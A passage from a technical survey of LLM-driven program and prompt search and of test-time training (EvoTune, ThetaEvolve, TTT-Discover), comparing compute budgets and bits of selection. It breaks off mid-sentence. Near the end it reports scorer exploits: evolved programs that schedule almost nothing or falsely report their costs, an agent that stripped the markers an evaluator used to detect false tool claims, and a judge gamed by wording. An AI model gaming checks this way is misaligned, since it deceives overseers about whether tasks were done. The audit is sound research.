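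The comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, where the samples run out, so it covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving at that point, so Oved and colleagues treat evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds. Sampling had mostly levelled off, with the last doubling of the samples adding less than 0.5% on three tasks and 1.4% on Heilbronn. It added 3.6% on Cloudcast, so the lower-bound argument is weaker there.

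The choice of model matters more than the choice of unit. On Cloudcast, PRISM and transaction scheduling, the average ratio at equal tokens is 1.02 with GPT-5 mini and 1.30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evolution may help more when a model's first attempts fall further short of its best, but the study doesn't test this.

Runs that use equal numbers of tokens can also differ in cost. Samples have short prompts, so output probably makes up more of their tokens, and providers charge more for output. Sampling also produces about six times as many programs to test. Testing costs little for circle packing, but testing one coding agent on 60 tasks can cost $350, and testing six times as many agents would cost far more than the longer prompts. When evaluation is expensive, comparing methods at equal numbers of candidates is more appropriate.

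### Splitting 512 calls

Whoever runs a search must also decide how to divide the budget. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, studied a very simple search. In each generation, the model writes N edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores higher. With T generations, the number of calls is

C = T × N

If T is 1, every call edits the starting program. If N is 1, the run is a single chain in which each call builds on the best earlier result.

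Xing and colleagues tested five open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with up to 512 calls and ten runs per setting. Their tasks were circle packing, Heilbronn with 11 points, and a distance task. The distance task is to place 16 points in the plane so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. They scale the scores so that a fitness of 1 matches the best published result. If V is the average fitness, the remaining gap roughly follows

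log(1 − V) = β + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N

For the distance task with Qwen3 8B, the fitted values are β = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. Because c is negative, extra generations help more when each one is broad, so a balanced split does best. The best number of generations for 512 calls follows from

log T = ½ log C + (a − b) / 2c = 3.12 − 0.39 = 2.73

This gives about 15 generations of 33 programs. The next table compares the formula with the averages that Xing and colleagues measured.

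| Generations | Programs per generation | Fitness from the formula | Measured fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.909 | 0.944 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.959 | not reported |
| 64 | 8 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| 128 | 4 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.849 | 0.820 |

The single chain is clearly the worst choice. The other measured splits are too close to rank with ten runs each. The formula underestimates how well writing all 512 programs at once works. On circle packing, c is close to zero and many splits do about equally well. Xing and colleagues present the formula as a description of their data and don't claim it predicts results on new tasks.

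A search can also split the same 512 calls among several shorter runs. Xing and colleagues kept ten single chains going and used bandit rules, similar to the one in ProTeGi, to decide which chain got the next call. Average fitness on the distance task rose from 0.820 to 0.960.

The long runs suggest why this works. Three of the ten found an arrangement with 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, which scores 0.960. If each of ten short runs also had a 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Short runs may have a lower chance, but one of the long runs found the arrangement after only 19 generations.

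Having several runs may matter more than how the calls are divided among them. With Llama 3.1 8B on the distance task, giving the runs equal turns reached 0.951, the same as the best bandit rule. With Qwen3 8B on Heilbronn, the best bandit rule reached 0.874 and equal turns reached 0.715, but the standard error of the 0.874 is 0.17. Pools of 5 to 20 runs usually did best. In a pool of 50, each run had only about ten calls.

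The best split also depends on the search method. According to *Evolution or Illusion?*, a budget of about 800 candidates on PRISM works best as 4 runs of 196 candidates with EvoX and as 36 runs of 22 with OpenEvolve. The split matters little on PRISM, though, because even forty full runs improved either method's score by less than 0.1%.

### More calls or a better model

A small model with many calls can sometimes do as well as a larger model with fewer calls. Xing and colleagues found that larger models did better at equal numbers of calls. But when they converted the calls to FLOP, leaving out cached tokens, the curves for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided on the distance task. On circle packing, the curves for the two larger models also coincided until they neared the best published result.

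This trade stops working when the model is too weak for the task. Qwen3 1.7B had no statistically significant gain from building on earlier programs. Models of the same size can also differ widely. On Heilbronn, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average of 0.25 at its best split, compared with 0.67 for Qwen3 8B. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) similarly finds that a model's general ability and its usefulness for improving programs are distinct skills, and recommends taking this into account when choosing a proposer.

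A better model can also get past a limit that more calls don't remove. The two-circle arrangement can't score above 0.960. Qwen3 8B's average only just reached that score at the best split of its 512 calls, while Qwen3 14B averaged 0.981 at its best split.

### Why runs stall

Runs with identical settings can produce very different results. Xing and colleagues read the programs from their runs and found that a run's result depended mostly on which kind of program it settled on early.

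On circle packing, some programs place the circles in rows with fixed sizes, which can't score much above 0.89. Others pass a rough layout to a numerical optimizer, which adjusts the positions and sizes and gets close to 1. In one run, an optimizer first appeared at generation 13, and the score soon reached 0.998. Another run produced variations on rows for 437 generations, and then its score jumped from 0.82 to 0.98 in one step.

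On the distance task, one run got stuck on an optimizer program that scored 0.67 and didn't improve in its remaining 504 generations, while the runs that found the two-circle arrangement used simple geometry. No general hint such as "use an optimizer" would have helped on both tasks, but starting several runs makes it more likely that each kind of program gets tried.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves when they edit a program many times. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, even if it wasn't an improvement. They compared the structures of the resulting programs, ignoring details such as whether an agent turns left or right. In 87% of the 150 chains in their main experiment, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, compared with about 143 for random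 edits.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 structures, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. Models with reasoning turned on also produced more variety. Gurkan and colleagues used a tiny language for controlling an agent on a grid, so the effect may be weaker in Python. Selection could also push a search away from the programs it keeps returning to. Still, a chain of 200 candidates may contain much less variety than its length suggests.

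### Do archives and islands help?

Archives and islands should prevent this kind of repetition, but they often bring no measurable benefit in short searches. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) uses neither. The method asks the model for 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best one and repeats. Xing and colleagues used the same basic search with far fewer edits per generation.

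With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, Hill Sampling matched or beat the published circle-packing record in 14 rounds, or 7,168 candidates. The run took about four and a half hours on eight H100s, which would cost about $73 at $2 per GPU-hour. The new total of 2.635983085 exceeds the previous record by less than 0.00000001, so circle packing leaves almost no room to measure the benefit of a larger budget.

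On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's result after 70 rounds, or about 36,000 candidates. Beck and colleagues also tried larger sets of parents, diversity rules, separate populations and feedback from running the code. None gave a significant advantage, though the researchers ran each method only three times.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence on repetition, but the number of rounds may explain the difference. The circle-packing run made at most 14 successive changes to a program, while Gurkan and colleagues' chains usually kept producing new variants for the first 50 to 100 steps. Sampling hundreds of edits to the same program also gives the model many chances to produce an unusual one.

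Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They started from the same simple search and added parts such as archives, randomly chosen parents, islands and tree search. They tested 30 versions on 12 combinations of model and task, using over 3.1 million candidates. No version was reliably best. Versions close to the full OpenEvolve design generally did worse than simpler ones with a little extra exploration.

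Each version had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed modest advantages. The runs were also short, at 160 to 1,600 candidates, and archives and islands may need longer runs to help. Xing and colleagues note that in ThetaEvolve, which processes 204,800 candidates in one run, small archives improved faster at first but large ones did better once many candidates had been processed.

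#### More thought per candidate

Another option is to make fewer candidates and put more work into each. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) compared OpenEvolve with Vesper, in which a coding agent inspects the code and studies earlier test results before it submits a program. Each had 40 million tokens:

| System | Candidates | Tokens per candidate |
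|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1,671 | 23,900 |
| Vesper | 452 | 89,600 |

Vesper passed OpenEvolve's final score after about 5 million tokens, or roughly 56 candidates, and later beat AlphaEvolve's result. But Vesper used a version of GPT-5.2 specialized for coding, while OpenEvolve used the ordinary version, so we can't credit the gain to the extra work alone.

This can be reconciled with the finding that cheap samples do nearly as well as costly candidates, because the tokens are used for different things. In Oved and colleagues' runs with GPT-5 mini, reasoning made up only 5% to 24% of an evolved candidate's tokens, and prompts account for much of the rest. Vesper's agent uses a larger share of its tokens to work on the problem. Long prompts full of earlier programs and long investigations by an agent both raise the cost per candidate, but there is little reason to expect them to improve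 results equally.

### Which tasks reward more search

Evolution works best on tasks where good programs keep leading to better ones, and Heilbronn seems to be one of them. Oved and colleagues found large gains on it with two models. In Xing and colleagues' Heilbronn runs with Qwen3 8B, average fitness rose from 0.34 for edits of the starting program to 0.67 when later generations built on earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues also found some of tree search's clearest gains on Heilbronn. The three groups' results agree, but they cover only this one problem.

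Some record results also depended on many successive changes, such as the 15 behind AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication result, or on many attempts, such as FunSearch's 140 at the cap set record. FunSearch also did worse without good earlier programs in its prompts. The small benchmarks above would be a poor guide to searches like these. The records show that a large search can succeed, but measuring how much evolution contributed would require equally large runs of simpler methods.

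Room for improvement is the clearest sign that more search could help. Qwen3 8B reached 0.989 on circle packing with 512 edits of the starting program, so even a perfect search would have added little, but it reached only 0.34 on Heilbronn. The model must also be able to write better programs. Llama had even more room to improve on Heilbronn than Qwen3 8B but gained less.

A bad starting point can waste a large budget. Beck and colleagues tried to improve a bound on the sums and differences of sets of integers. Hill Sampling reached about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score in two rounds, and none of the other methods found anything better. The starting program searched only integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers in the thousands or millions. When Beck and colleagues removed that program, explained what good sets look like and used a different model, the score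 rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

The evaluator must also distinguish better programs from worse ones. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of 120 visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid turns into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. A model wrote two programs per puzzle, and an evolutionary search then rearranged their code without further model calls. This solved about nine more puzzles than submitting the two original programs, and half the searches took seven seconds or less.

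Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues quadrupled the search limits in 188 cases that had reached them, and no outcome changed. They had found programs that reproduced all the examples for 106 puzzles, but at most 68 of those puzzles were solved. A program that fits every example already has the highest possible score, so the score can't be used to tell whether the program follows the right rule.

A short trial can give some idea of whether a larger search is worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues found that early progress predicts the final score. They started several search methods on the same task, stopped the weaker runs partway and gave the remaining calls to the stronger ones. With the same total budget, this did better than choosing one method at random or running them all to the end. Including a batch of independent samples in the trial would also show whether evolution has an early lead over independent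 sampling.

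## Systems that evolve text and train weights in the same run

A program search uses each candidate's score to decide which programs to keep, but it doesn't improve the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning also needs scored answers, so since 2025 several groups have trained the model on the search's candidates while the search is still running. The same candidates then improve both the archive of programs and the model's weights.

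### EvoTune

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTune, which adds training to a search much like FunSearch. Each prompt contains two earlier programs with their scores, and the model writes eight new ones. After every 3,200 programs, the search pauses for training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Each training phase starts again from the original weights and uses good programs from the whole search so far, which helps keep the model's output varied.

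Surina and colleagues compared EvoTune with the same search without training, using three small models and ten runs per setting. The tasks were bin packing, finding short routes between cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. After 22,400 programs, EvoTune's best 50 programs scored higher on average for every model and task. On bin packing with Llama 3.2 1B, these programs used 3.73% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.35% without training.

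In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, EvoTune did better after 16,000 programs than the plain search did after 22,400. Training therefore saved over a quarter of the samples, but it probably didn't save compute. Each training phase makes two passes over the accumulated programs. Without filtering, the six phases that can affect the search would process 134,400 programs, six times as many as are generated during the search, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. EvoTune filters out weaker programs, so it uses less compute than this, but probably still several times as much as the plain search. Training is most worthwhile when testing a program takes a lot of time or compute.

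Nearly every training run raised the programs' average score. Raising the scores of the best programs took more careful tuning, and only the best program matters in a search for a record.

### ThetaEvolve

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains the model with GRPO after every batch of programs. At each step, the search picks 32 parents from an archive of up to 10,000 programs, and the model writes 16 edits of each. GRPO compares the 16 edits of each parent with one another. An edit that only reproduces a program already in the archive gets a penalty, because the model could otherwise learn to return the best program unchanged.

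The table gives average scores over three runs. Each step produced 512 programs, and the runs without training had more steps. The autocorrelation tasks involve finding functions that give tighter bounds on mathematical constants, and the Hadamard task involves finding a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with a large determinant.

| Model | Task | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Circle packing | 2.350 (200 steps) | 2.099 (600 steps) |
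| 1.5 billion | Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.641 (200) | 1.677 (600) |
| 1.5 billion | Hadamard | 0.481 (100) | 0.492 (300) |
| 8 billion | Circle packing | 2.63598 (65) | 2.63595 (100) |
| 8 billion | Third autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.521 (65) | 1.549 (100) |
| 8 billion | Hadamard | 0.570 (65) | 0.552 (100) |
| 8 billion | Second autocorrelation | 0.944 (65) | 0.942 (100) |

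A run with training uses about four times as much compute per token, so if the answers were equally long, the small model's trained runs used about a third more compute than its untrained ones. That is close to a matched comparison, and the trained runs did better on two of the three tasks. With the larger model, the trained runs did better on all four tasks but used about 2.6 times as much compute. The untrained runs had improved very little between steps 65 and 100, so extra steps probably wouldn't have closed the gap on most of the tasks.

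To check what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues also trained it with a reward only for producing a valid edit. It scored 1.678 on the third autocorrelation task, no better than without training. Training that always started from the initial program did worse than searching with frozen weights, which suggests that the archive is essential. On hard problems the model is very unlikely to write an advanced program in one attempt, so it needs good intermediate programs to learn from.

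Training wasn't necessary for either record in the paper. The 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with and without training. The record for the first autocorrelation task came from a run without training that started from AlphaEvolve's best solution and made small adjustments.

### TTT-Discover

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective to favour the best candidates instead of the average. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains the open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem. In one case, the problem was to write a fast GPU kernel, a program that carries out a single operation on a graphics chip. Each iteration goes as follows:

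1. The search picks eight parent kernels from the archive.
2. The model reasons about each parent and writes 64 new versions of it, for a total of 512.
3. The evaluator checks that each kernel gives correct results and times it on an H100. Faster kernels score higher, and incorrect ones score zero.
4. The search adds the new kernels and their scores to the archive.
5. One training step updates the weights using all 512 attempts.

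The next iteration uses both the new archive and the new weights. After 50 iterations, or 25,600 rollouts, the search returns the fastest kernel.

The search chooses parents with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

where Q(s) is the best score among the kernels written from parent s, or its own score if it has none. P(s) is larger for kernels that rank higher in the archive, T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) counts those of s and its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term works like the bonus in ProTeGi's bandit rule.

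In the training step, an attempt with score R has a weight of

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

before a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares them with their average and gives −1, 0, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the formula gives −0.94, −0.58, −0.58 and +2.10, so training makes only the best attempt more probable. TTT-Discover adjusts β as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives too little credit to small improvements later.

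#### Separating search from training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately on the kernel problem, with 25,600 rollouts for each version. The table gives each version's best runtime in microseconds. The fastest human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on the archive |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
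| Training on the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training that favours the best | 5,274 | 1,203 |

On this problem, search with the archive alone cut the runtime by 61%, while training alone cut it by at most 1.5%. Combining the archive with training that favours the best attempts brought the runtime 42% below the archive's result, compared with only 4% for ordinary training.

These figures seem to come from one run per version, and the versions had equal numbers of rollouts but not equal compute. By the same rule as before, the frozen model could have written about 100,000 kernels with the compute that the full method used. Its scores had stopped improving, though, so a longer run of the same search might not have helped much.

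#### Results and cost

TTT-Discover set records on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem and the first autocorrelation task, and its programs would have won two past programming contests. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation task and didn't significantly beat the best human kernels in one kernel competition.

A run costs about $500, assuming each rollout uses 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 output tokens. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) lowers the cost of training by updating only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a variant of TTT-Discover with only 384 rollouts. It takes about 32 hours on one GPU, which costs $64 at $2 per hour.

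#### What remains after the run

TTT-Discover returns only the best solution. The weights are trained to solve that one problem and have no further use. This makes the training compute more like search compute, because the user can't spread it over later tasks.

The trained weights can still be useful in later searches. Wang and colleagues took a model that ThetaEvolve had trained on circle packing and used it in new searches without further training. Its solutions improved faster than the original model's on circle packing and were better on average on two tasks it hadn't trained on. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains models on search data from 371 optimization tasks to make them better proposers before a new search begins.

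### Could a better search do the same?

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against training during a search. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed training from ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover and gave the frozen model written notes instead. Every few steps, the model reads recent results and records practical lessons about errors, along with the ideas behind changes that raised the score. It receives the practical lessons when writing each later candidate. For half of these candidates, it also works out how to apply a recorded idea to the parent program or proposes a new idea.

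The frozen model with notes beat the published training results on all five mathematical tasks. On the second autocorrelation task with gpt-oss-120b, the best score was 0.9537 for the frozen model alone, 0.9591 with training and 0.9608 with notes. The notes took about a sixth as much compute as training.

Liu and colleagues copied the training scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, so small differences between runs can affect the comparison. When they ran ThetaEvolve with frozen weights and no notes, it reached 0.9474 on the second autocorrelation task, slightly above the 0.9469 that Wang and colleagues had reached with training. Wang and colleagues' own frozen runs had peaked at 0.9434. The difference between the two groups' frozen runs was at least as large as the apparent benefit of training.

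Simple methods can also do well. On Erdős's problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 and AlphaEvolve 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 0.380906 by drawing 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model, with no archive. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that two simple baselines matched or beat existing program-search methods in every area tested. They conclude that the set-up around the search matters more than the search method.

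The objection is persuasive for these mathematical tasks, where a frozen model with better notes seems to match training at much lower cost. It is weaker for the kernel problem, where training made a large difference and Liu and colleagues report no results. A search could also combine notes and training.

### Combining prompt optimization with training

A prompt optimizer can also share its rollouts with a training method. BetterTogether, from *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024), first optimizes a system's prompts, then trains the model on successful runs that used those prompts, and finally optimizes the prompts again for the new weights. The paper compares eight sequences, including one that only optimizes prompts, twice, and one that only trains weights, twice. These help separate the benefit of combining the two methods from the benefit of an additional round of optimization.

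*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) uses a version of GRPO for the training stage. Prompt optimization followed by GRPO improved accuracy by 11% on average over the original model and by 5% over prompt optimization alone. The 5% gain is the better estimate of what training adds, though the combined method also has a larger budget.

Some 2026 methods update both text and weights in the same loop. In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), the model attempts each question several times under each of several prompts. Suppose it gets three of four attempts right with prompt A and one of four with prompt B. The weight update and the prompt search both use these eight attempts. The weight update compares each attempt with the average for its own prompt, while the prompt search compares the two averages.

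Prompts can also help with questions that the model always gets wrong. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, because none scores above the group's average. *P²O* (2026) evolves prompts for these questions, then trains the model's gains from the prompts into its weights so that it can eventually answer without them.

Combining text evolution with weight training doesn't always help. In the HoVer experiment described earlier, running GEPA before or throughout training did not improve final accuracy over reinforcement learning alone.

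### Training agents and their scaffolds together

*HarnessX* (2026) evolves an agent's scaffold and trains its model with GRPO on the same stored runs. Its best success rate on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, was 41.7%, compared with 37.4% when only the scaffold evolved. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the best rates were 54.0% and 49.0%, respectively. The weight updates take extra compute, so these gains don't show that training is a better use of a fixed budget.

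When a run changes both the scaffold and the weights, a scaffold evolved for one version of the model can fit the next version badly, as *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) warns. Such systems therefore often alternate, holding one part fixed while they improve the other. *VACE* (2026) also tests each scaffold change with the current weights before accepting it.

*Evo²* (2026) trains only the model that edits the scaffold and keeps the model that carries out the tasks fixed. A higher score must then come from a better scaffold, which makes the results easier to interpret.

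### Similar methods at a small scale

Program search and reinforcement learning have converged in method. In ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, the archive supplies the starting points for training, and the weight update compares the variants of one parent with each other. The kernel results show that removing either the search or the training changes what the other can do.

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning also share infrastructure. Reinforcement-learning software generates answers in large batches, and ThetaEvolve does the same even without training. It produced 204,800 programs in 5.4 hours, while OpenEvolve, which sends requests one by one, took 63.6 hours on the same four chips. Searches that never update weights therefore also benefit from this shared infrastructure.

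Systems that evolve text and train weights in the same run still operate at a much smaller scale than large RL training runs. The main runs of EvoTune, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover used roughly 20,000 to 100,000 rollouts, similar to the GRPO run in the GEPA comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 200 times as many rollouts as TTT-Discover uses on one problem and cost about 400 times as much. At 19,000 tokens per rollout and about 5 billion active parameters, a TTT-Discover run takes roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. This is about the same as the middle estimate for a hyperagents search and at most 1/350 of the compute used for R1-Zero.

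## How budget turns into optimization pressure

A TTT-Discover run and a hyperagents search take about the same amount of compute. TTT-Discover uses 25,600 scores to adjust the model's weights, while a 100-iteration hyperagents search uses its scores to choose among about 100 agents. So two methods can use equal compute but apply different optimization pressure, meaning how far selection by score changes a system's behaviour.

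Much of a budget can be spent on things that add no optimization pressure, such as longer rollouts or repeated tests of the same candidate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often gets a single pass-or-fail reward for a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens. EvoPrompt got one reward for about every 300 tokens.

### Counting bits of selection

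One way to measure how much the scores can steer a search is to count the results they could lead to. Suppose the randomness in the model's writing is fixed in advance, so only the scores can vary. If the scores pick one of n finished candidates, there are n possible results, and the choice supplies at most log2 n bits, or about 13 bits for 8,000 independent programs.

A search that builds on its own results can get more bits from fewer candidates. If it decides 200 times in a row whether to keep a change, its decisions could lead to 2^200 different programs. In reinforcement learning, every reward can affect the weights, so 24,000 pass-or-fail rewards could lead to 2^24,000 different updates.

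| Process | Most bits the scores can supply |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 200 independent candidates | 7.6 |
| Choosing the best of 8,000 independent candidates | 13 |
| 200 successive keep-or-reject decisions | 200 |
| 24,000 pass-or-fail rewards used to update weights | 24,000 |

A search that uses more compute doesn't necessarily have a higher ceiling. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, 8,000 independent samples took about 40 million tokens, while an evolutionary run of 200 candidates took about 5 million. If each of those 200 candidates led to one keep-or-reject decision, the evolutionary run could get 15 times as many bits from an eighth of the tokens.

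For independent candidates, the ceiling also limits how much more common a behaviour can become. If one program in a million uses a certain trick, the best of 8,000 programs has at most a 0.8% chance of using it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit on the overall change, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

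KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8,000, the limit is about 8.0 nats, or 11.5 bits. It doesn't apply to a search that builds on earlier programs, because each accepted change affects what the model is likely to write next.

### Noise, repetition and written feedback

A decision to accept or reject a change provides a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. A search that rejects nine changes out of ten gets at most 0.47 bits per decision, or 94 bits from 200 decisions. GRPO loses information in a similar way when every attempt in a group fails. With 12 attempts per question and a 1% success rate, this happens in 89% of groups.

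Because scores are noisy, many of the bits reflect luck instead of quality. Liu and colleagues tested prompt optimizers with 250 rollouts and compared prompts' scores during the search with their scores on new questions. The median correlation was 0.20, and the chosen prompt typically beat the average of the compared prompts by 1.7 points. At that correlation, the top scorer of 12 prompts in the search would typically be 1.6 standard deviations above average there but only 0.3 above on new questions. However, most of the compared prompts were the search's highest scorers, which are harder to tell apart than a random set.

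Selection also supplies fewer bits when candidates are similar. Gurkan and colleagues found that 300 successive edits to a program usually produced fewer than 20 different structures. Choosing one of 20 structures supplies 4.3 bits, whereas choosing one of 300 would supply 8.2.

A search can also use more than one bit per candidate. GEPA chooses parents by their scores on each example, so a full test on 300 examples can supply up to 300 bits. If a search used the outcome of every rollout this way, it could get at most one bit per rollout, the same limit as in reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards.

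A limit based only on the information in scores doesn't apply when the proposer also receives written feedback. A compiler error or a list of missing documents can contain hundreds of bits, and the proposer can write the useful parts into the next candidate. The proposer can also copy in a correct answer from the feedback, which is why GEPA takes its feedback from different examples than those it uses to compare candidates.

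### What prompts, programs and weights can hold

Text-level search might still be weak if prompts are too short to hold what it learns. Prompts also depend on abilities the model already has. In *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), the optimized prompts measured for GPT-4.1 mini ranged from 227 to 2,922 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so GEPA's 2,105-token HotpotQA prompt could in principle hold about 35,000 bits. That is more than the 24,000 bits in the table, though readable English uses only a fraction of this capacity.

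Weights can hold far more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, to memorize random tokens. On a very small model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At the lower rate, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

Reinforcement learning seems to need very little of this space. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that even small adapters match full training in reinforcement learning, as expected, because the rewards contain so little information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates that information at roughly one bit per rollout. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning and then compresses the result into a few kilobytes. For comparison, GEPA's prompt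 for HoVer has 12,135 characters, or about 12 kilobytes.

#### What reinforcement learning stores

Tan and colleagues also compared GRPO with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Both methods trained the same kind of adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions and reached about 94% accuracy, up from 77%. The model stored about 193 bits specific to those 2,000 examples under supervised training and about 57 under GRPO. GRPO's 48,000 rollouts could have supplied up to 48,000 bits, but the 57 bits don't include what the model learned from the rewards about addition in general.

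In another test, the training data included secret codes that the model could get right only by memorizing them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. For each code that appeared 64 times in the data, the GRPO model wrote 1,536 answers, at most 10 of them correct. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it received no reward for those codes.

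A pass-or-fail reward can reinforce a long answer that the model already gives sometimes, but it can't supply one that the model never gives. A prompt optimizer that reads the correct answer could copy it into the prompt. The weights have much more room than a prompt for new facts and skills, but text-level search may add a particular fact more quickly.

A program or scaffold has fewer limits than a prompt because it can contain arbitrary code. It can run tests, make repeated attempts, look up stored answers or search through billions of mathematical constructions. The computer running the code provides these abilities, so the model doesn't need to have them.

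### A few bits can be enough

A small amount of selection can sometimes greatly change a result. Chen tested DCPS, a simple method that, like APE, has the proposer write prompts from examples and keeps the best one. On HotpotQA, DCPS chose among 20 prompts, which supplies at most 4.3 bits, and accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 59%. Some of that gain probably came from the examples the proposer saw rather than from selection.

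A larger search budget is also more likely to find rare harmful changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a numerical example with five possible answers, one of which is poor but gets the highest score. The model gives that answer only 0.5% of the time. Average true quality is 0.31 without selection and rises to 0.68 when the search picks the highest-scoring of 8 answers. With 100 answers it falls to 0.29, worse than without selection, even though picking one of 100 takes only 6.6 bits. If the scorer instead overrates the model's most common answer, quality falls as soon as selection begins.

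For the same reason, KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different algorithms optimize, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns against using it for this. A large change in behaviour may be unrelated to the score, while a small, targeted change can affect the score a great deal.

### Scorer exploits in text-level search

The clearest evidence that text-level search can apply strong optimization pressure comes from Oved and colleagues' audit of their own experiments. On transaction scheduling, the AdaEvolve method's winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the scorer accepted it, and the method appeared to score 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. Once programs had to schedule all 300, the ratio at equal tokens fell to 1.02.

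In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score. A search that picks high scorers as parents will keep copying an exploit once it finds one.

Picking the best of several runs makes the problem worse. The exploit won only 3 of 120 runs across the three methods. If each run had that 2.5% chance, the best of 40 runs would be an exploit 64% of the time, even though choosing one run out of 40 supplies only 5.3 bits of selection.

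The audit found faults in three of the five scorers:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A false report of its own costs | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No faults found | 0 of 120 |
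| Heilbronn | No faults found | 0 of 120 |

Oved and colleagues found no exploits in the circle-packing and Heilbronn tasks, probably because those evaluators check the output directly. Whether exploits appear also depends on the proposer. When they repeated the scheduling runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

Scaffold search has also produced exploits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false claims.

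Prompts can exploit a scorer just by changing the wording. Wahi describes a prompt edit that raised a language-model judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

These cases show that text-level search can find serious exploits, but not how often it does so compared with training the weights. Training the weights can also lead to exploits. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward based only on correct formatting rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

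### Overfitting as the budget grows

A search can also overfit when the scorer has no flaw, by choosing candidates that happen to suit the test examples. The bits of selection limit how large this effect can be. By a standard result in learning theory, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the m test examples are a fair sample, the average overestimate is at most

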